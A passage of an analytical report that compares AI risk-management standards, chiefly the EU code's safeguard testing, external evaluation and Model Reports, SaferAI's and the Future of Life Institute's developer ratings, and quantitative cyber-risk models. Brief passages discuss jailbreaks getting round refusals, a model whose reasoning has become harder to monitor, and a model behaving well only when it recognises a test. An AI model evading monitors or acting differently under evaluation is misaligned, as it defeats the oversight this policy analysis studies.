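Under Appendix 3.3, the more signatories rely on their safeguards to judge risk acceptable, the more thoroughly they test them. The tests include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's refusals). Signatories consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented them, and "the probability that the effectiveness of their mitigations will change in the future".

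A test can't supply that probability, because it measures only how a safeguard performs today. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer estimates a 30% chance that within six months someone will publish a trick that raises this to 40%. The expected rate after six months is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%, about three times today's. Since signatories only have to take the probability into account, they could write "filters may weaken over time" without giving a figure. The appendix scores 2 (will) on safeguard effectiveness.

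Measure 7.3 has a more useful reporting rule. Signatories compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place. If a developer reported 2% a year for the fully elicited model and 0.1% with safeguards, readers would know that it relies on its safeguards to remove 95% of the risk, and they could check whether the tests support that.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories also appoint qualified, independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. It also exempts developers that search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but still fail to appoint anyone qualified. Those developers must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

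The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't explain when a fee becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from the developer probably isn't independent, but reviewers might disagree about one that earns 10%. In a call for workshop participants, the European Commission said that the AI Office was working with experts on requirements for independence and qualifications.

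In its information requests of August 2026, the AI Office asked developers about external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies received the safety questions, along with guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Those guidelines could make the appendix more precise without a change to the code.

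Signatories choose their own evaluators. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that the company committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Skipping the institute would not breach Appendix 3.5 if another qualified evaluator had tested the model.

After releasing a model, signatories give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

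But the code doesn't require developers to show evaluators the risk estimate. Appendix 3.4 lists the information evaluators receive as appropriate, including the model's specification, training data, test sets and earlier results. The list doesn't mention scenarios, the risk model or the estimate. Suppose a developer assumes that one criminal group a year will try a certain attack, while an outside expert would have said 50. If the expert is right, the developer's estimate is too low by a factor of 50, but the expert could spend a month testing the model without learning of the assumption. A nuclear peer reviewer would see such an assumption, because the reviewer examines the analysis itself.

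Measure 8.1 is the part of the code closest to peer review. Signatories assign someone to provide internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that their risk assessment processes are adequate. A developer can decide that internal assurance is enough, and a sound process can still contain a bad assumption. According to The Decoder, outside testing under the code's first draft "may also include a review of appropriate" elements, but that review was optional.

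The only remaining reviewer is the AI Office, which receives the estimate and can question it but would have to do the whole review itself, because it has no peer review to rely on. Independent review scores 2 (will), with the note that the outside evaluators test only the model.

### Models that resemble older ones

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. The developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must not lead to materially different scenarios, must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

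A developer that meets these conditions for a risk can skip outside evaluation of it. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, because new outside tests would probably reveal little.

But the benchmark condition needs to specify a sample size. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is about 14 points, so a developer could mistake a substantial improvement for noise. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points.

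Small gains in capability can also add up over several releases. The code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A model exempt from external evaluation can then become the next reference model once it has completed the developer's own assessment. After five releases, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, the newest model would be 10 points above the one that outsiders tested. Developers must include a safety margin for uncertainty, but a firmer rule would compare every new model with the last one that external evaluators examined.

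### The Model Report

Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. Siméon Campos, founder of the rating organisation SaferAI, describes these reports in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* as "basically system cards", the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests and safeguards. Unlike system cards, Model Reports have contents prescribed by the code, and the AI Office receives them unredacted unless national security laws require redactions.

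The report starts with a description of the model, including a specification of how the developer intends it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already write such documents, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out. The rest deals mainly with risk:

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with details of its safety margins
- foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
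- the results of risk modelling, the risk estimates, and the assumptions about how people will use the model
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation
- any available reports from external evaluators

The item on conditions would be especially useful with numbers. Suppose a developer expects 10 attempted attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, a 1% chance of succeeding. That comes to 0.002 successful attacks a year. If the developer's limit is 0.01 a year, the justification fails once the bypass rate exceeds 10%, and an inspector could monitor that rate alone. But a developer can also satisfy the measure by writing "if our safeguards become much less effective", so the measure scores 2 (will) on uncertainty.

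Signatories include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a reader understand the test but are a weak check on its quality. If a bug spoiled 10% of the transcripts, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 29 samples, the chance of missing it falls below 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it will probably need to. Documentation scores 3 (will) because anyone can count the samples, but the score covers only the evaluations, not the reasoning behind the risk estimate.

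If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late. Meanwhile, the signatory sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the risk landscape. The evaluation results and risk estimates can follow in the full report, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the main evidence.

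Signatories update the report when something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident, a new capability or a better test. If they deliberately change the model, they finish the update before releasing the changed version. They also update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. If a risk estimate falls from 1% to 0.3%, readers should be able to tell from the changelog whether the developer ran new tests or only changed an assumption. The six-month rule scores 3 (will) on updating.

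Under Commitment 10, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. They also keep track of key decisions and of why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method. The AI Office receives these records only on request.

### The numbers in the chapter

The chapter contains plenty of numbers, some binding and some not.

| Number | Where | Status | What it governs |
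|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Appendix 3.4 | Example | Effort |
| Five random samples per relevant evaluation | Measure 7.3 | Required | Reporting |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Measure 7.6 | Required, with exceptions | Reporting |
| First report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Measure 9.3 | Required, save in exceptional circumstances | Reporting |
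| Ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | Glossary | Definition of an outside attacker | Security |

None of these requirements limits the size of the risk or sets how precise an estimate must be. For example, twenty days of testing could include 50 attempts to bypass a filter or 5,000, which would give estimates of very different precision.

### What the public can see

Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they don't have to publish any for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises these conditions because they limit outside scrutiny of developers' safety practices (CSET, 2025). A summary needs only high-level descriptions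 of the results and safeguards, so a developer could publish one without any risk estimates.

The European Commission also does much of its regulatory work in private. It calls technical compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on system cards, which developers write for the public and which may differ from the reports they send to the Commission.

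A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how the developer counts refusals. According to Martino Lena's description of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refuses dangerous tasks in these tests, and OpenAI counts the refusals as successes. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 45 and refuses 25. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 40% if they are left out, and 55% under OpenAI's rule. If a risk tier began at 50%, only OpenAI's rule would put the model in it.

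OpenAI's rule is cautious and suits a decision about whether a model has reached a tier. It works less well as an input to a risk estimate, which needs a mean rather than an upper bound. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses would avoid most of the problem, and evaluators get access to such versions under Appendix 3.4 where appropriate.

A Model Report must explain how the developer scored its evaluations, so the AI Office should see a scoring rule like this one, though a public summary may omit it.

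The card also discloses that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and claimed that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Measure 7.5 gives almost the same case, a model whose reasoning is less legible to people, as an example of what belongs in a Model Report.

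For a risk estimate, the developer would also have to report how much monitoring had deteriorated. If monitors used to catch 95% of harmful actions and now catch 80%, the share they miss has risen from 5% to 20%, which quadruples the risk in every scenario that depends on them. If alignment is now the main safeguard, Appendix 3.3 calls for the most thorough testing of alignment. This is difficult because a model would pass even if it behaved well only when it recognised a test.

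## Independent ratings of developers' risk management

The AI Office can read developers' full reports under the EU code, but everyone else has to judge developers mostly by what they publish. Rating organisations do this by listing the elements of good risk management, weighting each one, and grading developers against the list. A rating scheme can therefore also serve as a rough draft of a standard, in which the criteria are the requirements and the weights show how much the raters think each one matters.

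The most detailed rating comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, the NIST profile and the EU code, it includes a criterion that a developer can fully meet only by stating a numerical limit on risk.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, taking into account everything a developer had made public. In its July 2025 ratings, the best developer scored 35%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) uses the current, narrower method, which grades only developers' safety frameworks, and covers 12 developers. It leaves out research papers and system cards, which describe one model at one time, because frameworks are lasting commitments. Including them would also have favored large companies, which publish more.

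The 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, including how a developer models the paths to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, including risk tolerance and thresholds
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring
- risk governance, which covers decisions, audits, oversight and transparency

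Two kinds of indicator connect the second dimension to the third. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous a model has become, and a key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. A developer sets thresholds for both and pairs them. For instance, it could commit to keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1% once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. If it can't, it should pause.

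Raters give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the topic, 25% means it addresses the topic partially, 50% moderately, and 100% to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). NRC staff drew the same distinction when they replaced "should" with "shall".

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two other researchers then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The team published the score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion.

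This procedure makes the scores easy to challenge, but it doesn't show how often two raters working separately would have agreed, because the reviewers already had a score in front of them. Every criterion also uses the same seven steps, whereas the nuclear capability categories have a different instruction at each grade. A developer that scores 50% therefore has to read the raters' suggestion to find out what 75% would require.

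### Criteria that require a number

Criterion 2.1.1.3 is the closest to a quantitative supporting requirement. Under it, a developer's risk tolerance must be "expressed fully quantitatively as a product of severity (quantitative) and probability (quantitative)". Two reviewers could easily agree on whether a framework contains both a severity figure and a probability figure, so the criterion gets a coverage score of 3 for acceptance criteria.

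A drafter should avoid the word "product", because very different risks can have the same product of probability and severity. The glossary by Stelling and colleagues has a better version, "<1% chance of >$500M economic damage per year", which keeps the two separate. It also states a period, which the criterion doesn't require.

Even this version allows the same probability for losses of very different sizes. Suppose one developer's model has a 0.9% chance a year of causing $600 million in damage, and another's has a 0.9% chance a year of causing $60 billion. Both are within the limit, although the second model's expected damage is 100 times larger. The limit would need to set a series of maximum probabilities, with lower ones for larger losses.

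Under the weaker criterion 2.1.1.2, a developer can describe a harmful scenario in words as long as it attaches a numerical probability. Criterion 2.2.1.2, "KRI thresholds are quantitatively defined for all risks", covers key risk indicators (KRIs). A developer can get some credit for naming a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark, without saying which result counts as the threshold.

The table has one criterion for each of the eleven elements, with two exceptions. One criterion covers two elements, and the element "acceptance criteria" has two criteria. A criterion's weight is the product of the percentages at each level of SaferAI's scheme. The coverage scores have the label "criterion" instead of a verb.

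| Criterion | What earns full marks | Share of total weight | Best score by any developer | Element | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Covering the main risks in the literature, with a list of them | 5.0% | 75% | Risk identification | 3 (criterion) |
| 1.3.1 | Publishing a risk model for each risk | 4.0% | 50% | Documentation | 2 (criterion) |
| 1.3.2.1 | Breaking paths to harm into measurable steps, for example with event trees | 2.8% | 50% | Scenarios | 2 (criterion) |
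| 1.3.2.3 | Giving risk models a probability and a severity, in words or numbers | 0.6% | 75% | Parameter estimation | 2 (criterion) |
| 1.3.3 | Having outside experts review the risk models | 2.0% | 50% | Independent review | 2 (criterion) |
| 2.1.1.3 | Stating risk tolerance in numbers | 2.3% | 0% | Acceptance criteria | 3 (criterion) |
| 2.2.1.2 | Stating key risk indicator thresholds in numbers | 2.2% | 25% | Acceptance criteria | 3 (criterion) |
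| 2.2.2.2.2 | Stating in numbers how well safeguards against misuse must work | 0.9% | 10% | Safeguard effectiveness | 3 (criterion) |
| 2.2.3 | Showing, with a quantified confidence level, that the paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance | 3.3% | 50% | Uncertainty; quantification and aggregation | 3 and 2 (criterion) |
| 3.2.1.1 | Matching attackers' efforts when testing a model | 1.5% | 90% | Evidence about the model | 2 (criterion) |
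| 3.2.1.2 | Repeating tests at set intervals of time and of growth in computing power | 1.3% | 100% | Updating | 3 (criterion) |

SaferAI's criterion 1.3.3 would improve on the EU code by having outsiders review the risk model and be accountable for their opinions. The EU code's outside evaluators test the AI model but don't have to see the risk estimate. Like the EU code, though, SaferAI's criteria don't require a developer to add up its risks across scenarios.

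Five criteria have a numerical requirement in their titles: the two on tolerance, the one on key risk indicators, and one each for security and for safeguards against misuse. Together they account for about 8.6% of the total weight. A developer that did everything else perfectly could therefore score over 90% without stating a tolerance or a threshold in numbers. A numerical limit on jailbreaks (0.9%) has about the same weight as a "strong tone from the top" (0.8%). A drafter can use these criteria as requirements but shouldn't keep the weights.

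### Twelve frameworks, and no complete risk tolerance

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The risk tolerance column covers whether the developer defined a tolerance and how it arrived at one.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% |
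| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |

Every developer scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at about 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk. That earned 75% on the criterion that accepts descriptions in words. Meta got 10% on a second criterion for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risks, and 0% on a third, which requires a fully numerical tolerance. These three criteria average about 28% and make up 80% of the score. Meta got nothing for the remaining 20%, which covers outside consultation and comparison with other industries.

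xAI and OpenAI put numbers on severity but not on probability. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither says how likely such an event may be before it stops a release, so each supplies half of a risk tolerance. xAI doesn't define any tolerance for loss of control.

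Most thresholds for key risk indicators use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches by achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining this for several months. A reviewer could check the speed but might not be able to check whether an improvement counts as generational.

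Meta's threshold applies when a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so whether a model reaches it depends on what other models can do. If two developers build equally dangerous models a month apart, the second model does not uniquely enable anything, and its developer could release it without reaching the threshold.

Developers did better on scenarios. Meta pairs each catastrophic outcome with a threat scenario and the capabilities it would need, such as automating an entire attack on a well-defended company network. xAI breaks down how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps. Stelling and colleagues consider this breakdown the best practice in the industry.

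xAI gives no probabilities for the steps, and the result is very sensitive to them. If an attacker with the model's help gets through each step half the time, all five succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 80% per step, the figure is 33%. NVIDIA does have a formula, likelihood × severity × observability, but doesn't seem to apply it to any scenario.

The raters also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if it adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion. The ceiling is 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. The raters suggest that companies could improve their governance by copying banks or nuclear operators, but that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Someone drafting a quantitative standard could borrow good clauses on governance and security from existing frameworks, but would have to write most of the numerical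 clauses from scratch.

### Numbers that disappeared

Two developers revised their frameworks while SaferAI was rating them, and both frameworks became less precise. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the August version did not. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and the model's cyber test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. The August version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and no longer committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards.

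Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold at substantially accelerating AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also allows the company to justify a release by comparing the risk the release adds with what competitors' models already do.

Each company may have had good reasons, such as learning that a threshold was badly calibrated. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat. A standard could require a changelog for frameworks, as the EU code does for Model Reports.

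Comparisons with competitors can also let risk grow gradually. If five developers each accept 10% more risk than the last, the fifth model is 61% riskier than the starting point (1.1⁵ = 1.61), although no single step looked large. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a cautious developer if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

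### The AI Safety Index

The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assesses companies using 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 8 November 2025 and sent the companies a survey. Eight experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

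Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.67 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.08). The other five scores were xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98). These five are so close that their order means little. If one of the eight experts had graded Meta a full letter grade higher throughout, its average would have risen by 0.125 and it would have come fourth instead of sixth.

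The indicators are topics such as "Human Uplift Trials" and "Risk Analysis & Evaluation". Judged by name alone, they score 1 as requirements. Developers also have no fixed target, because the panel sets its own weights. The panel gives individual companies more specific advice. It recommends that Anthropic replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk, which would score 3 as a requirement.

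The panel recommends that Google DeepMind set cyber thresholds that reflect the volume of attacks. If a model helps criminals launch 10,000 simple attacks a month and 0.1% succeed, ten organisations are harmed each month. A threshold based on the sophistication of a single attack could miss this harm.

The report also contains a numerical limit, though it isn't one of the indicators. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that developers can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He compares this to the requirements for nuclear reactors but doesn't say which requirement he means. He says that companies' leaders put the risk at one in ten or even one in three, but those estimates have no stated period, so they can't be compared directly with his annual limit.

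The July 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven reviewers, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic got a C+ again, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

In July, the reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". SaferAI had given its highest score for pause commitments, 50%, to three of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) and to xAI.

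Anthropic's case shows how quickly a rating can become outdated. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally and came with a long public explanation. Stelling and colleagues mentioned version 3 in a later revision of their paper but did not rescore the company.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta completed the survey only for the July edition, and xAI only for the winter one. Other things changed too, so survey participation may not explain the changes in rank, but a rating that relies on disclosure can change without any change in the risk.

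### Letter grades without numbers

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a qualitative approach. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and graders give each criterion a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The rubric is meant to allow nuanced comparisons between frameworks and encourage a race to the top. The paper includes a sample grading, but Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal that Alaga and colleagues did not apply.

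One of the criteria is robustness. Two graders could easily disagree about whether a framework is robust enough for a B, so a criterion like this scores 2 at most. SaferAI's raters similarly object that a term like "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect that a framework with high scores on their own criteria would also do well on the rubric.

SaferAI rates frameworks on whether they contain a commitment, and its raters acknowledge that they can't tell whether the commitment is any good. A developer that announced it would accept a 10% chance per year of killing a million people would earn full marks for stating a numerical tolerance. It would lose marks only for not justifying its departure from other industries' norms, a criterion worth 0.9% of the total. An expert assigning letter grades could give the same developer an F.

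### Promises and practice

A framework describes what a developer says it will do, so its score can overstate how well the developer manages risk in practice. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A score can also be too low, because a company with careful internal procedures and a short framework would be rated poorly. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices that developers should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

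Developers can also make commitments in documents other than the ones rated. All 12 developers scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, but several have signed the EU code, which limits how long they can delay publication of some evaluators' findings. A drafter who relied on the 0% scores would wrongly conclude that no developer had made a commitment of this kind.

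The AI Safety Index does take into account what developers do in practice, for example through benchmark results and testing before release. This partly explains why the ratings disagree. SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the index and another rating, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments, which Meta's framework has more of.

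California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a vague commitment is safer for them than a numerical one. SaferAI's raters acknowledge that precise commitments carry this legal risk but consider it part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. A standard that set the same minimum for every developer would remove some of the advantage of being vague.

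### Whose weights

SaferAI's researchers set the weights according to how important they thought each criterion was, and which company ranks first depends on those weights. With the four dimensions weighted equally, Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%. If risk analysis and evaluation counted for 40% and the other three dimensions for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.2% to 31.6%. A reader interested mainly in quantitative risk assessment could defend the second set of weights.

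Small differences between developers also deserve little trust because the paper reports some figures inconsistently. Anthropic's score is 34% in the main results and 35% in an appendix. The overall peer ceiling is 51%, 52% or 54% depending on the section, and the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 28%, 30% or 39%. A change to a single grade can also matter. Moving Meta from 50% to 25% on the criterion for publishing risk models, which carries 4% of the weight, would lower its overall score by one point and erase its lead over Google DeepMind. These details don't affect the finding that no developer has a numerical risk tolerance, because every developer got a zero.

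The raters aren't neutral either. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and discloses this in a footnote. The Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, as Axios points out. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. An endorsement may reflect a company's attitude, but it isn't evidence about the risk from a particular model, so a technical standard would have to leave it out.

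Advocacy doesn't make a score wrong, and readers can check SaferAI's scores because the quotations and reasoning are public. They can't check the individual grades in the Future of Life Institute's index this way. SaferAI says that its benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. This is a fair answer to developers who feel held to the standards of much older industries, but it also means that a score of 34% doesn't show how dangerous a company's models are.

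Some developers have defended choices that lowered their ratings. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models, arguing that research on their likelihood is too immature. NIST similarly left out speculative risks. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing about version 3 of its policy, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. These arguments support wide ranges and regular revision, but they don't explain why a developer couldn't state a provisional number.

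Mistral, which failed in the July index, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said that businesses can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone. Customers who want controls can add them, but an attacker who downloads the model can leave them out, so a risk estimate for an open-weight model has to include attackers' success rate without safeguards.

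## Which requirements exist, which are missing and how the missing ones could be worded

Each cell gives the highest coverage score for one element in one source, and the clause that score is based on. SaferAI's criteria represent the ratings because they are the most detailed. For ISO/IEC 23894, a score of 0 or "at least 1" is based only on the headings.

| Element | ISO/IEC 23894 (should) | NIST profile (suggested) | EU code (will) | SaferAI (criterion) |
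|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | At least 1 (6.4.2) | 2 (MS-3.2-001) | 3 (2.1) | 3 (1.1.1) |
| Scenarios | At least 1 (6.4.2) | 2 (GV-3.2-005) | 2 (2.2, 3.3) | 2 (1.3.2.1) |
| Evidence about the model | 0 (no heading) | 2 (GV-1.3-003) | 2 (App. 3.1, 3.2) | 2 (3.2.1.1) |
| Parameter estimation | At least 1 (6.4.3) | 3 (MS-2.11-002) | 2 (3.1, 3.4) | 2 (1.3.2.3) |
| Safeguard effectiveness | At least 1 (6.5) | 3 (MS-2.7-005) | 2 (App. 3.3) | 3 (2.2.2.2.2) |
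| Quantification and aggregation | At least 1 (6.4.3) | 1 (MEASURE 2.6) | 2 (4.1) | 2 (2.2.3) |
| Uncertainty | 2 (4, Table 1) | 3 (MS-2.13-001) | 2 (4.1) | 3 (2.2.3) |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 1 (6.3.4) | 2 (GV-1.3-002) | 2 (4.1, 4.2) | 3 (2.1.1.3) |
| Documentation | 2 (6.3.1) | 2 (GV-4.3-002) | 3 (7.3) | 2 (1.3.1) |
| Independent review | 0 (no heading) | 2 (MS-1.3-003) | 2 (8.1, App. 3.5) | 2 (1.3.3) |
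| Updating | At least 1 (6.6) | 2 (MG-3.1-003) | 3 (1.1, 1.3, 7.6) | 3 (3.2.1.2) |

The EU code and SaferAI's criteria call for action on all eleven elements, and the NIST profile does so on all but aggregation. All three expect a developer to list harms, describe how they could happen, test the model, set its own limits, record the results and revisit them later. They also have the same gaps. No source scores 3 on scenarios, evidence about the model, aggregation or independent review. A scenario should be written in prose and a review should produce a verdict, but a quantitative standard can't let each developer decide how to add up risks.

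For a few requirements, only one source has wording worth copying. SaferAI has it for a numerical risk tolerance and for outside review of the risk model, the EU code for mandatory risks and for handing over raw test transcripts, and NIST for the error of a test metric.

### What the Oxford analysis found

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards, such as the one for medical devices. It does not score clauses or cover the NIST profile or the EU code.

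The two comparisons agree where they overlap. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to connect their thresholds to risk only implicitly, and rarely explain in their frameworks how a test result translates into a likelihood or severity. The researchers also could not tell whether tiers in different frameworks, or even within one framework, represent the same level of risk. These findings support SaferAI's low scores but are only partly independent of them, because three of the memo's authors, including Gealy, work at SaferAI.

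The memo also supplies some of the detail missing from the heading of clause 6.3.4 in ISO/IEC 23894. Organisations that set risk criteria should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep measurements consistent, and treat combinations and sequences of risks. An organisation can consider all of this without writing anything down, so the score stays at 1. These are still decent topics for someone drafting the missing clauses to cover.

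Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require developers to tie thresholds to severity and likelihood, and to explain why they chose a qualitative or a quantitative approach. This requirement would score 2 on the coverage scale. A developer could comply by tying a threshold to a harm described as "severe" but "unlikely".

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an earlier meeting convened by the same initiative, goes further and recommends that developers estimate risk in numbers wherever modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably wide, developers should use a set of representative scenarios, and where that also fails, capability tiers. The EU code instead makes capability tiers the default and a risk estimate an optional addition. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical estimates because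 it has a long record of incidents and because small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones.

### Published models of AI risk

The most complete attempt so far to put numbers on AI risk comes from SaferAI, which argues for quantitative risk management as well as rating developers on it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine types of cyberattack. For each type they estimate four factors and multiply them:

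expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $10 million a year. If an AI model raised attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 3%, the loss would be $22.5 million a year.

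The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The analysts take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first estimate every factor for attackers without AI, using case studies and threat intelligence. Then they estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A simulation combines these estimates into a probability distribution for the annual loss.

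With models at the level of October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is an artefact of using a language model to simulate experts for these scenarios. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the mean of a skewed quantity. The cyber paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

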